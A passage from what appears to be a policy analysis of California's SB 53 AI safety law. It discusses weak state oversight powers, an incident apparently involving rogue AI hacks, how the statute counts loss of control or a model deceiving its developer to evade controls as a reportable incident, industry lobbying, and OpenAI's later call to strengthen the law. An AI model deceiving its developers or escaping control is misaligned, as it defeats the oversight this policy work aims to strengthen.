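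The state's means of checking compliance are also fairly weak. Under SB 53, it receives reports and employee tips but gains no new power to test models or inspect developers' records. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

The Hugging Face attack shows why the second recommendation matters. It led outside experts to ask whether OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold. Yet the state said the attack didn't meet the threshold for reporting under SB 53, California's main AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the statute, losing control of a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count without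 anyone being hurt, but only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke this behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed its reporting rule so that some kinds of incident are reportable only if they cause actual harm, according to the Assembly's analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, now thinks the governor should have signed his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

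OpenAI has also changed its position. In August 2026 it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company asked that the law "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

An amendment could require every framework to state how the developer will treat a model while a finding is inconclusive and how long the developer has to decide. The amendment would not need to set technical thresholds. A developer could still choose a weak rule, but it would have to publish that rule, and the Attorney General could enforce it.
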